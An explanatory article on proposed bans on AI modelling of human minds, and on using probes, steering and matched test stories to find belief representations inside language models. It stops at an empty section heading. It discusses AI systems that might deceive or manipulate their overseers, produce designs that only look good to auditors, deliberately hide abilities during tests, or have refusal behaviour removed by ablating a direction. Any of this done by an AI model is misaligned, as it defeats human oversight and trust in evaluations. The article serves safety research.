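# Detecting and Penalising Theory-of-Mind Representations Inside Neural Networks

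## Why anyone would ban an AI from modelling minds, and what the ban acts on

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, know or feel, and to use that to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in children and animals for decades. More recently, AI researchers have looked for it in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. These networks learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing. Stories, arguments and emails are full of people who know different things, so a network that keeps track of who knows what will predict such text better than one that doesn't.

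Most research on theory of mind in neural networks treats it as a skill a good assistant should have. A few researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, have asked whether some systems would be safer without it. They propose, in effect, a mind-modelling ban, which would require an AI to represent minds in no more detail than an allowed class of simple models does. Enforcing such a ban on a neural network requires finding where the network represents what people believe or want, suppressing those representations, and showing that they stay suppressed.

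### The behaviourist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the idea most plainly in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas. The entry describes an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". In that circle, a "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, and Arbital's summary compares such an AI to a psychologist from the period when discussing people's inner lives was frowned upon.

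Several dangers seem to depend on a good model of minds. An AI that understands its programmers in detail can work out how to deceive or steer them. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person, so the AI could create and perhaps hurt someone while making an ordinary prediction. Arbital calls this "mindcrime". An AI that can reason about its own mind can also rebuild itself more easily. The oddest of these dangers comes from modelling distant, hostile superintelligences. Yudkowsky returned to it in a list of design principles for a work of fiction, a project that *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* mentions. A reader reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. One of its rules is that the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". The reasoning is that an accurate model of a hostile mind has to reproduce hostile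 thoughts, and something might leak from the simulation into the system that runs it.

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that understood materials and machines deeply, but people hardly at all, could still do something important. He did not present the ban as a solution to alignment. Most of the work on corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction and shutdown) would remain, and the ban would rule out asking the AI for help understanding human values.

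The entry also lists requirements for a working version, including a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human, even when it is modelling something that humans have partly affected. Yudkowsky imagined two kinds of design that might manage this. One is a cleanly engineered AI that detects when a modelling problem is turning into a mind-modelling problem and routes it to the allowed models. The other is a fixed, fully understood algorithm that needs human approval for each new subject it models, though he worried about an AI that opened a new human-modelling subject every second. Today's language models fit neither description, because their abilities come from training and nobody specified where in the network each one is located.

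Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the same page that the idea seemed too improbable to deserve attention yet. He thought it would be shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the ban made the problem much easier, because if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably surface elsewhere. This second objection is harder to answer, because it means that if the ban fails, the system was already unsafe.

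### The debate over human models

In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They used "human models" to mean any model that a system learns of human preferences, approval or behaviour, a broader category than theory of mind. Much safety research relies on such models, since a common plan is to have the AI learn what people want.

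Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and engineers test it on invented cities before trusting it with the real one. The engineers need to know how likely a design is to be good, given that it looks good. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good one, because the AI had no way to aim at appearances. If it has also learned what people approve of, it can produce designs that please the judges but don't work. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The higher the student's score climbs, the less anyone can infer from it about what the student knows. They concede that some of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system will, over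 many rounds, select for whatever gets past them. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker.

They add that bugs do more damage in a system full of information about people. A system that accurately represents human preferences but has a single sign error might pursue the reverse of what people want, while a puzzle-solver with the same bug would just fail at puzzles. They also argue that a system that models humans well is very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them.

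Kumar and Garrabrant themselves describe the difficulties of keeping an AI from modelling people, chiefly that it makes the AI less useful. In a rough calculation, a designer picking one behaviour out of *N* candidates needs about log₂ *N* bits of information about what people want, if each bit halves the field. An AI that has received and correctly understood that many bits has, in effect, a good model of people. Withholding them keeps the AI ignorant of people, but also leaves it further from doing what they want. It is also hard to withhold them completely, because a transit system is designed for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries information about whoever set it.

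An overseer can judge an AI by its results alone, such as whether a proof is valid or a protein folds, or can also judge the reasoning behind them. Feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about how humans think, and a system trained on it will learn some of that information. Designers who want an AI that knows nothing about its overseers therefore have reason to rely mainly on feedback on results, which gives them less control over how the AI reaches those results. Even then, the AI may not stay ignorant, because a sufficiently capable system with goals of its own would have reason to learn about the people who control the resources it needs.

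A ban on all reasoning about people may be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative reasoning alone. Inspectors may one day be able to tell whether a network is working on physics or reasoning about people. Telling honest from manipulative reasoning about people looks much harder, since both use the same knowledge. This supports a ban for systems with narrow technical jobs, such as designing proteins, but does very little to justify one for a general assistant, which needs to know what its user means.

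### Language models and the milder remedy

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of humans than one trained in an artificial world. Developers later trained the most capable AI systems on human text.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes risks to users and risks from AI systems dealing with one another. Language models can infer a writer's age, gender, education and social standing even from anonymised text, and a better grasp of people's beliefs and preferences would make fraud better targeted. AI systems might also exploit each other's weaknesses, escalate conflicts or collude under supervision. Nguyen suggests research into methods that limit these harms while keeping the useful part of theory of mind, but does not propose a ban. The examples are unlearning (further training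 that makes a model lose a chosen capability), representation engineering (finding and editing the patterns inside a network that stand for a concept) and latent adversarial training (training a model to behave well even while someone disturbs its internal state). A ban would need much the same tools, and they would have to do more. The survey cites experiments in which researchers altered the patterns that represent beliefs inside a model and so changed how well it answered questions about false beliefs, but it reports no trial of any of the three methods as a safeguard against the risks it lists.

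Deception requires theory of mind almost by definition. The psychologists Wimmer and Perner pointed out in 1983 that a deceiver's plan has to include another person holding a false belief, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) argued on similar grounds that safety tests should measure theory of mind, although the open models they examined had improved less at it than at reading comprehension.

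*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly recent models in a simulated building, where each had to bring about a list of beliefs in the characters inside. The models could not persuade the characters by talking. They had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so that each character saw or missed whatever was needed to form the intended belief. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Every model, like the humans, did better when the goal was a true belief than when it was a false one, which is mildly encouraging. Still, these models were fairly good at planting false beliefs by controlling what someone sees, which is exactly the skill a mind-modelling ban is meant to prevent.

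### Why watching the answers is not enough

The easiest way to enforce a ban would be to question the model about other people's beliefs and check that it does badly, but a model could do badly and still have the ability. Nguyen suggests that a misaligned model might deliberately hide its ability during a test. Even without such intent, a network can compute something that doesn't appear in its output.

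*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for ordinary facts, such as who wrote a book. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from each of three open models, then tested how well different methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. Each method's score was the share of right–wrong pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher. Some methods used only the probabilities that the model gave to its outputs. Another used a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the network's internal numbers. The probe scored higher in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for one model to 57% for another. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

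A starker case comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did. The model answered YES every time, so its answers carried no information at all. A probe on its internal state separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

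Villuri and colleagues also show that such a result is easy to over-read. Before a model outputs a word, it gives every possible word a score. The gap between the scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe. The model favoured YES so heavily that the gap never fell below zero. Moving the cutoff between YES and NO away from zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In a larger model, the probe added almost nothing beyond the output scores.

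Neither experiment concerned mental states, so they bear on a ban only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a model that fails every question about other people's beliefs might start passing them after four examples, with no retraining. An inspector should check the output scores before concluding that anything lies deeper in the network. The inspector should also look deeper, because *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read a story character's belief from inside two fairly small models.

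### Anna's key

Most of what follows uses one short story. Anna puts a key in a drawer and goes into the garden. While she is outside, Ben may move the key to a jar. If he does, Anna may or may not see him through the window.

Three facts settle everything. *L*₀ is the key's first location, *L*₁ is its current location, and *S* records whether Anna saw the move (1 if she did, 0 if not). Her belief *B* follows from them:

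*B* = *L*₁ if *S* = 1, and *B* = *L*₀ if *S* = 0.

| Does Ben move the key? | Does Anna see? | Where the key is | Where Anna thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Makes no difference | Drawer | Drawer |
| Yes | Yes | Jar | Jar |
| Yes | No | Jar | Drawer |

Only the bottom row separates Anna's belief from the facts. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. A character misses a change, and the person being tested must predict where that character will look. *L*₀, *L*₁ and *S* are all physical facts about a key and a line of sight, and a system whose task doesn't involve minds might need any of them. A network represents Anna's belief only when it combines them in the right way. It is hard to define how much combining a ban should allow.

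### Where the belief would sit in a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running list is the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds something to it. In outline, for layer ℓ:

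*x*(ℓ+1) = *x*(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream on entering the layer. The attention part is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. When the story reaches "Anna will look in the", a head can copy "drawer" from several sentences back. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies, in a similar task, heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world and heads in later layers that retrieve the answer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

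A network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from an input, and they differ for every input. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how each layer computes, and they stay the same for all inputs after training. Training sets the weights using a loss, a single number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. The gradient of the loss gives how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each weight. Training repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, *w* ← *w* − η∇*L*, where *w* is the weights, ∇*L* is the gradient and η is a small step size. It repeats this step an enormous number of times.

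Enforcing a ban can mean detecting the banned representation, suppressing it at run time, or removing it. Detection reads the activations and changes nothing. In Anna's story, a detector would report that the network encodes "Anna thinks the key is in the drawer". Run-time suppression edits the activations while the model works, for instance by deleting the pattern that carries Anna's belief before later layers can read it. The weights still produce that pattern on every run, so anyone with a copy of them can restore the ability by leaving out the edit. Removal changes the weights themselves so that the network no longer computes the belief. There is then no edit to switch off, though further training may rebuild the ability. After a clean removal, the model would still answer correctly that the key is in the jar and that Anna first put it in the drawer, but it could no longer use the fact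 that she missed the move to work out where she will look.

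## Deciding what counts as modelling a mind

Every method of enforcing a mind-modelling ban starts from labelled examples. Someone collects inputs on which the network is modelling a mind and others on which it isn't, and a detector learns whatever separates the two sets, whether or not that difference is mind-modelling. Arbital's definition leaves open which minds the ban covers and which simple models belong on the whitelist. Anna's story doesn't resolve this either, because Anna is a character in a text, and most of the dangers that motivate the ban concern real people, such as the AI's users and programmers.

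### Four possible targets

A ban on modelling minds could cover the beliefs of characters in a text, the traits and mental states of the current user, the system's model of the people overseeing it, or its tendency to attribute minds to animals, machines and itself.

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use fictional characters, whose beliefs are the easiest to label because the writer decides who saw what. But Aoshima and Akiyama warn that skill at reading about people may not carry over to interacting with them, partly because a story supplies facts that nobody has in a live conversation. A network that has stopped tracking a character's beliefs may still track its user's.

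*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the inferences a language model makes about its user during an interaction. In its test cases, a user mentions, for example, a habit of lifting heavy weights, then asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves. The model has to fill in fields such as gender, occupation and religion. Most of these fields don't describe mental states, so a detector trained on Anna's beliefs could miss the model's guesses about them, even though those guesses would help anyone trying to manipulate the user.

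The right label for a user model is what the model believes about the user, which may differ from the truth, as Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. A wrong guess about someone's education is still a model of that person. Holmov and colleagues obtained their labels by asking the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation and averaging over different orders of the options. This works for a cooperative model, but a model that hid its abilities would make the labels unreliable. They also found that changing the model's internal representation of the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. A complete ban on user models might therefore remove something that current safety behaviour depends on.

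Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits depends most on how the system models its overseers. The nearest thing researchers have measured is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished tests from real use in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, though the models seldom mentioned being tested. But recognising a test requires much less than modelling the tester, since a model might recognise one from multiple-choice formatting alone. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that smaller models rely more on such formatting and larger ones more on context.

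### Crediting things with minds

Developers already suppress the fourth target to some extent. They train chatbots not to claim consciousness or feelings, because such claims can feed delusions in some users. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, investigated whether this also makes models worse at reasoning about people. They took three small open models and approximately undid their safety training by deleting one direction from the residual stream. Let *r* be a vector of length 1 that points from the model's average activations on harmless requests towards its average on harmful ones. The edit replaces each residual-stream vector *x* with

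*x*′ = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

The result has no component along *r*, and the model largely stops refusing dangerous requests.

The edited models rated chatbots, robots, animals and even oceans as having more of a mind than the unedited models did, by about 1.6 to 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not change significantly. A follow-up on the same models, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, gave a similar picture:

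| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mind credited to itself (0–10) | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| Mind credited to chatbots (0–10) | 2.41 | 4.39 |
| Mind credited to animals (0–10) | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Mind credited to humans (0–10) | 7.00 | 7.57 (not significant) |
| Change on MoToMQA, a test of nested mental states | | −1.43 points (not significant) |
| Change on HI-ToM, another such test | | +0.17 points (not significant) |

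The follow-up also compared directions inside one model, Llama-3-8B, before and after the training that turned it from a text predictor into an assistant. The angle between the refusal direction and the direction for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110°, so the model came to treat such claims more like unsafe answers. The angle between refusal and theory of mind stayed at 86°. When the questions were about the same objects' physical traits, such as durability, the shift was not significant.

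A non-significant result doesn't prove that nothing changed. In the earlier study, HI-ToM accuracy fell by 4.17 points (*p* = .063), so a modest loss is still possible. Kim and colleagues also mention that all the models they had at the start of the project got worse at theory-of-mind tasks when the researchers suppressed claims of self-consciousness, and that this changed with newer releases. The separation between these claims and theory of mind seems to depend on how developers train a model, so future models may not have it.

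Still, the results are a good reason not to target this with a ban meant to prevent manipulation. A model can deny that it, or anything else non-human, has a mind and still predict people about as well as before. Neither study suppressed theory of mind to see what happened to the ratings, so it is unknown whether the reverse holds.

### Predicting people without a theory of them

A ban also needs a rule for what counts as modelling. Under a behavioural rule, any system that reliably predicts where Anna will look is modelling her, however it makes the prediction. A representational rule depends on how the system makes the prediction, and might count only a general model of how beliefs and desires cause actions.

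The two rules can disagree about the same system. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a simple scenario in which a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open in each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Muchovej and colleagues compared its predictions with a rule-based model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort, and with versions of that model that each left something out. GPT-4o's predictions best matched the full model.

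Muchovej and colleagues then changed the scenario, replacing the box and basket with two films at a festival, starting in 5 and 90 minutes, and the fruits with action and romance. Every case in the first scenario has an exact counterpart in the second, so a reasoner with one general theory should answer both alike. GPT-4o still agreed best with the full model, but less closely than before, and its predictions in the two scenarios correlated at only *r* = .48. When it worked backwards from Jason's actions, its inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well (*r* = .78), but its inferences about desires hardly did (*r* = .18). Even within one scenario, when the researchers gave GPT-4o the mental states it had inferred from an action, it often failed to predict that action.

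They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a theory of mind, which they define as a coherent, abstract and consistent causal model. However, they tested only one model, in a version from May 2024, and they think the weaker agreement in the second world probably comes from measuring cost in time instead of effort. A person might also mind a long wait more than a short walk. If their conclusion is right, GPT-4o would already satisfy a ban on coherent causal models of minds without any intervention, while predicting people reasonably well.

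What should count as modelling a mind depends on the danger a ban is meant to prevent. A con artist can do well with rules of thumb about people, so a ban on manipulation has to cover those too. A narrower definition could be enough if the worry is that a detailed simulation of someone might itself be a person. A set of rules of thumb that predicts which box someone will open is unlikely to be a person, so a ban aimed only at that danger could reasonably allow it.

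A purely behavioural rule can be too broad, though, because it would cover a system that had merely learned that people look for things where they left them. Aoshima and Akiyama therefore require test scenarios that nobody could solve by learning sequences of behaviour or noticing salient changes. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, is stricter and requires explanations of behaviour as well as predictions. A program that forecasts a pedestrian's path from past tracks would not meet this requirement, though the designers of a ban might well want to cover it.

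### How much detail to allow

Beliefs are only one part of theory of mind. ATOMS, a scheme that Beaudoin and colleagues introduced in psychology in 2020, has seven categories, and *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023) uses it to sort tests for language models. All seven fit into Anna's story with a little embroidery:

| ATOMS category | Example |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | Anna thinks the key is in the drawer |
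| Intentions | Ben means to hide the key |
| Desires | Anna wants to lock the door |
| Emotions | Anna is annoyed to find the drawer empty |
| Knowledge | Ben knows the key is in the jar |
| Percepts | Anna sees Ben through the window |
| Non-literal communication | "How helpful of you," says Anna, who doesn't mean it |

A ban could allow some rows and forbid others if the network handles them separately. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. Across 48 open models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated (*r* = .68) with accuracy on tests of pragmatics, the skill of working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did. Tsvilodub and colleagues call the evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive. If the mechanisms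 are shared, a ban on representing beliefs might also impair the model's understanding of sarcasm and hints.

A whitelist can also set a limit within a category. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest model of how this might work. It treats a theory of mind as a small programming language whose vocabulary determines which situations it can describe. The paper's language, memo, has commands such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". "Knows" links a character directly to a fact, while "thinks" creates a separate model of the world as the character sees it, which may be wrong. That model can contain another "thinks", which allows nested beliefs such as "Ben thinks that Anna thinks the key is in the drawer".

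Removing "thinks" and the related command "observes" gives a smaller language, which Chandra and colleagues call memo-junior. They suggest that it resembles the theory of mind of a three-year-old, because it can describe people who know things, want things and choose accordingly, but not people who are mistaken. Children of that age who find a pencil in a sweet box expect a friend who hasn't looked inside to guess "pencil". The closest possible program in memo-junior makes the same mistake. In Anna's case, it would set *B* = *L*₁ whether or not Anna saw the move, and predict that she looks in the jar.

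This suggests a series of possible whitelists, ordered from strictest to loosest. The first allows no mental states. The second allows knowledge and desires, as in memo-junior. The third adds first-order beliefs, which may be false, and the fourth adds nested beliefs. The compromise of allowing first-order but not nested beliefs would do little against deception. To trick Anna, Ben only needs to represent that she will wrongly look in the drawer, which is a first-order belief. Nesting matters for more elaborate schemes, such as guarding against an overseer who already suspects something. A whitelist meant to prevent deception would therefore have to stop at knowledge and desires, and an assistant limited to those could not represent that a user wrongly believes a file has been backed up. The loss would be large, since "thinks" appears 43 times in the 24 example programs in memo's documentation,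 compared with 87 times for "knows".

Memo-junior's grammar enforces the limit, because a program with "thinks" in it won't run. A trained network has no such grammar, so an inspector has to find cases where the allowed and forbidden models make different predictions, and check which prediction the network's activations match. For memo-junior's rung, that case is the one where Ben moves the key unseen. For higher rungs, an inspector could use the labels in *OmniToM* (2026), which marks each belief in a story with its order (how deeply it is nested), whether it is true, who had access to the relevant facts and where the belief came from, among other properties.

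### A test set built from Anna's key

The unseen move alone isn't enough to show that a detector has found beliefs. Anna's false belief is also an outdated record, the answer to a question and the first place that the story mentions, and a detector might be responding to any of these. Sahin and colleagues designed a set of matched controls that helps to separate them. Adapted to Anna, it looks like this:

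| Item | What happens | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Anna puts the key in the drawer and leaves. Ben moves it to the jar unseen. | Where will Anna look? | Drawer |
| True belief | The same, but Anna watches through the window. | Where will Anna look? | Jar |
| Outdated photograph | Someone photographs the key in the drawer. Ben then moves it to the jar. | Where does the photograph show the key? | Drawer |
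| Copied variable | `a = ["drawer"]`, then `b = a.copy()`, then `a[0] = "jar"` | What is `b[0]`? | Drawer |
| Aliased variable | `a = ["drawer"]`, then `b = a`, then `a[0] = "jar"` | What is `b[0]`? | Jar |

The true-belief story has the same people, places and question as the false-belief one. A detector that responds equally to both may be responding to Anna's name or to the key being moved. But a correct answer to the true-belief story proves little by itself, because a model that has read the whole story can answer from its own knowledge of where the key is. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) adopts psychology's requirement that a test keep a character's mental state distinct from the test-taker's, and notes that many tests of language models fail it for this reason.

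A photograph can be out of date, as a false belief can, but it involves no mind. A detector that responds to the photograph as strongly as to Anna's false belief is detecting outdated records. The two code items also remove the story. In Python, `a.copy()` makes a second list that keeps the old value, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes whenever `a` does. If the detector also separates these two items, suppressing what it finds could damage the model's ability to read programs. This is a practical concern because Sahin and colleagues found that much of the same machinery serves beliefs, photographs and code. They also included a story with no belief or photograph, only a question about the current state of the world, to isolate the processing needed to produce an answer.

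The false-belief and true-belief items in the table still have different answers, so a detector could separate them from the word "drawer" or "jar" alone. Sahin and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the places. If the key starts in the jar and Anna watches Ben move it to the drawer, the answer for her true belief is the same as for her false belief in the original story, and only the mismatch between belief and reality differs. A second kind of pair keeps the mismatch and changes the answer, and a third changes both. They built these pairs for three stories and one code template, with 129 to 198 pairs for each combination of contrast, template and direction.

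### How surface cues spoil the labels

Even carefully written pairs can differ in wording. In one of Sahin and colleagues' stories, Alice dyes her hair. In the false-belief version she avoids telling her friend, and in the true-belief version she immediately calls the friend with the news. A detector could separate the two by the word "calls". In their belief and photograph stories, the outdated location also always comes first. The code items are useful partly because the position can vary independently in them.

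Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used stories that also vary the position. They took 12 scenarios from a 2023 study by Trott and others and used 16 versions of each, covering every combination of four factors: whether the belief was true or false, which location was mentioned first, which was mentioned most recently, and whether the last sentence stated the belief ("John believes the book is in the…") or only implied it ("John looks for the book in the…"). Of 41 open models, 14 responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. Verbs such as "thinks" made both people and models more likely to attribute a false belief, whatever the character had seen. A detector trained on a test set that uses "thinks" more often in its false-belief stories will therefore partly learn to detect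 the verb.

A model may also pass a false-belief test because it has memorised the story and the right answer, since these tests are common in psychology papers and textbooks. Sahin and colleagues cite a study by Sclar and others that generated stories with unusual sequences of people coming, going and talking, and selected those that were hard for models. On these, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Newer models may do better, but labelling those two by their success on the standard story would have overrated them. Tsvilodub and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by having GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition. They checked the sets and found that nearly all resembled the originals.

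For the user target, wording can account for nearly everything. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined a well-known set of probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model's activations with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98. A simple classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in the conversations, and no activations, scored 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had written the conversations by playing users with assigned traits, and had evidently made those traits obvious. Garg concludes that the probes' scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user. Holmov and colleagues ran into the same trouble from the other side. Probes trained on prompts with explicit cues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. (The measure, macro-F1, gives rare and common categories equal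 weight, and 1 is perfect.)

Garg proposes reporting a probe's score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A whitelist could use the same arithmetic, with the floor set at the best score any allowed model of Anna can reach and only the part above it counted as a violation. The floor also shows whether changing the wording between training and testing has worked. In an example Garg takes from research on truth, probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller reached 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording alone scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The equivalent test for Anna would be to train a detector on keys and drawers and try it on the hair-dye story.

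## Finding belief representations with probes

An inspector can test whether a network represents Anna's belief by training a probe to predict that belief from the network's activations. If the probe is right much more often than chance on stories it has never seen, the activations contain information about the belief. Testing whether the network uses that information requires experiments that alter the activations (patching and ablation).

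### Training a probe

The inspector first runs the model on labelled stories and saves the activations. Each story yields a separate list of numbers for every layer and token position, so the inspector has to choose which to probe. Studies of belief usually use the last token, because these models process text from left to right and only the last position can draw on the whole story. To choose a layer, researchers usually train a probe at each one and keep the one that does best on a validation set. They can also probe every attention head separately, which gives a more precise location but takes many more probes. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so it would need 5,120 probes instead of 80.

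The standard probe is a logistic regression:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the probability that the label is 1. If *w* · *h* + *b* comes to 0, then *p* is 0.5, and if it comes to 2, *p* is about 0.88. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts only *w* and *b*, to minimise the cross-entropy loss over *N* examples with true labels *y*:

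*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

This loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. Moving the activations in the direction of the weights *w* raises *p*. Researchers use such directions for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change what the model does.

Picking the best of many probes makes false positives more likely. Suppose an inspector tests one probe on each of 1,000 heads, using 40 validation stories, and none of the heads contains any relevant information. Each probe will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so the best will probably score around 75% by luck. The inspector therefore needs to test the best probe again on stories that weren't used to choose it.

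Those stories should also differ in kind from the training stories, first with new names and objects, then with new templates, and then with new tasks, such as predicting what Anna will do when the training examples only asked what she thinks. Even success on another benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models given ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored competitively, and that these gains carried over to other tests. Existing benchmarks may therefore share patterns that a model can exploit without simulating anyone's mental states step by step, and a probe could exploit them too.

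### Anna's view and the facts

Most later work on belief probes builds on Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), who studied two open models of about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Their stories came from the BigToM collection. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't. Zhu and colleagues added a statement to the end of each story, in this case about what the pitcher contained, and ran the models on the combined text.

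They then trained two probes on every attention head. One predicted whether the statement was true from the protagonist's point of view. The other predicted whether it was true for an "oracle", a reader who knows everything. For Anna, with Ben always moving the key from the drawer to the jar, the labels would be:

| Does Anna see the move? | Statement | True for the oracle? | True for Anna? |
|---|---|---|---|
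| Yes | The key is in the jar | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The key is in the drawer | No | No |
| No | The key is in the jar | Yes | No |
| No | The key is in the drawer | No | Yes |

In Mistral-7B, heads in many layers predicted the oracle label well, and the best reached 97.8% accuracy. For the protagonist label, most heads did no better than guessing, and the best, in layer 10, averaged 78.3% over 100 random splits of the data. A third kind of probe chose among all four combinations of labels, one for each row of the table. Its best head scored 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

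The table shows why 75% is the relevant baseline for the 78.3% result. The oracle label depends only on the statement. Anna's label depends on both the statement and whether she saw the move, and neither fact alone predicts it. If a head held the two facts separately, a linear probe on it could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. Zhu and colleagues used 75% as the threshold in their significance tests, and all ten of the best heads passed. So the network had probably combined the two facts to some extent, as representing a belief requires. But these heads beat 75% by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, which is much less impressive than 78% against 50%.

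The directions that the probes found also changed the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues asked the models what each protagonist believed, and shifted the outputs of the most accurate heads while the models answered:

| Shift | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both right | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
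| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

"Both right" is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly. Pushing Mistral towards the protagonist's view did not help, but pushing it away from the facts improved its accuracy on false beliefs. The direction that combined the two doubled its accuracy on false beliefs and nearly doubled its "both right" share. In DeepSeek, a similar shift raised accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points, but the "both right" share rose by only one point, less than with a random direction. The steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that people are mistaken, but not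 much better at telling when they are.

Directions from this task also helped Mistral predict what mistaken characters would do, raising its accuracy from 30% to 40%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, going from 57.5% to 57.7%. This suggests that belief directions can be changed without disturbing everything else, which is encouraging for a ban. However, these experiments aimed to improve belief tracking, and a direction that strengthens an ability when added won't necessarily remove it when deleted.

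### Reading the premises instead of the belief

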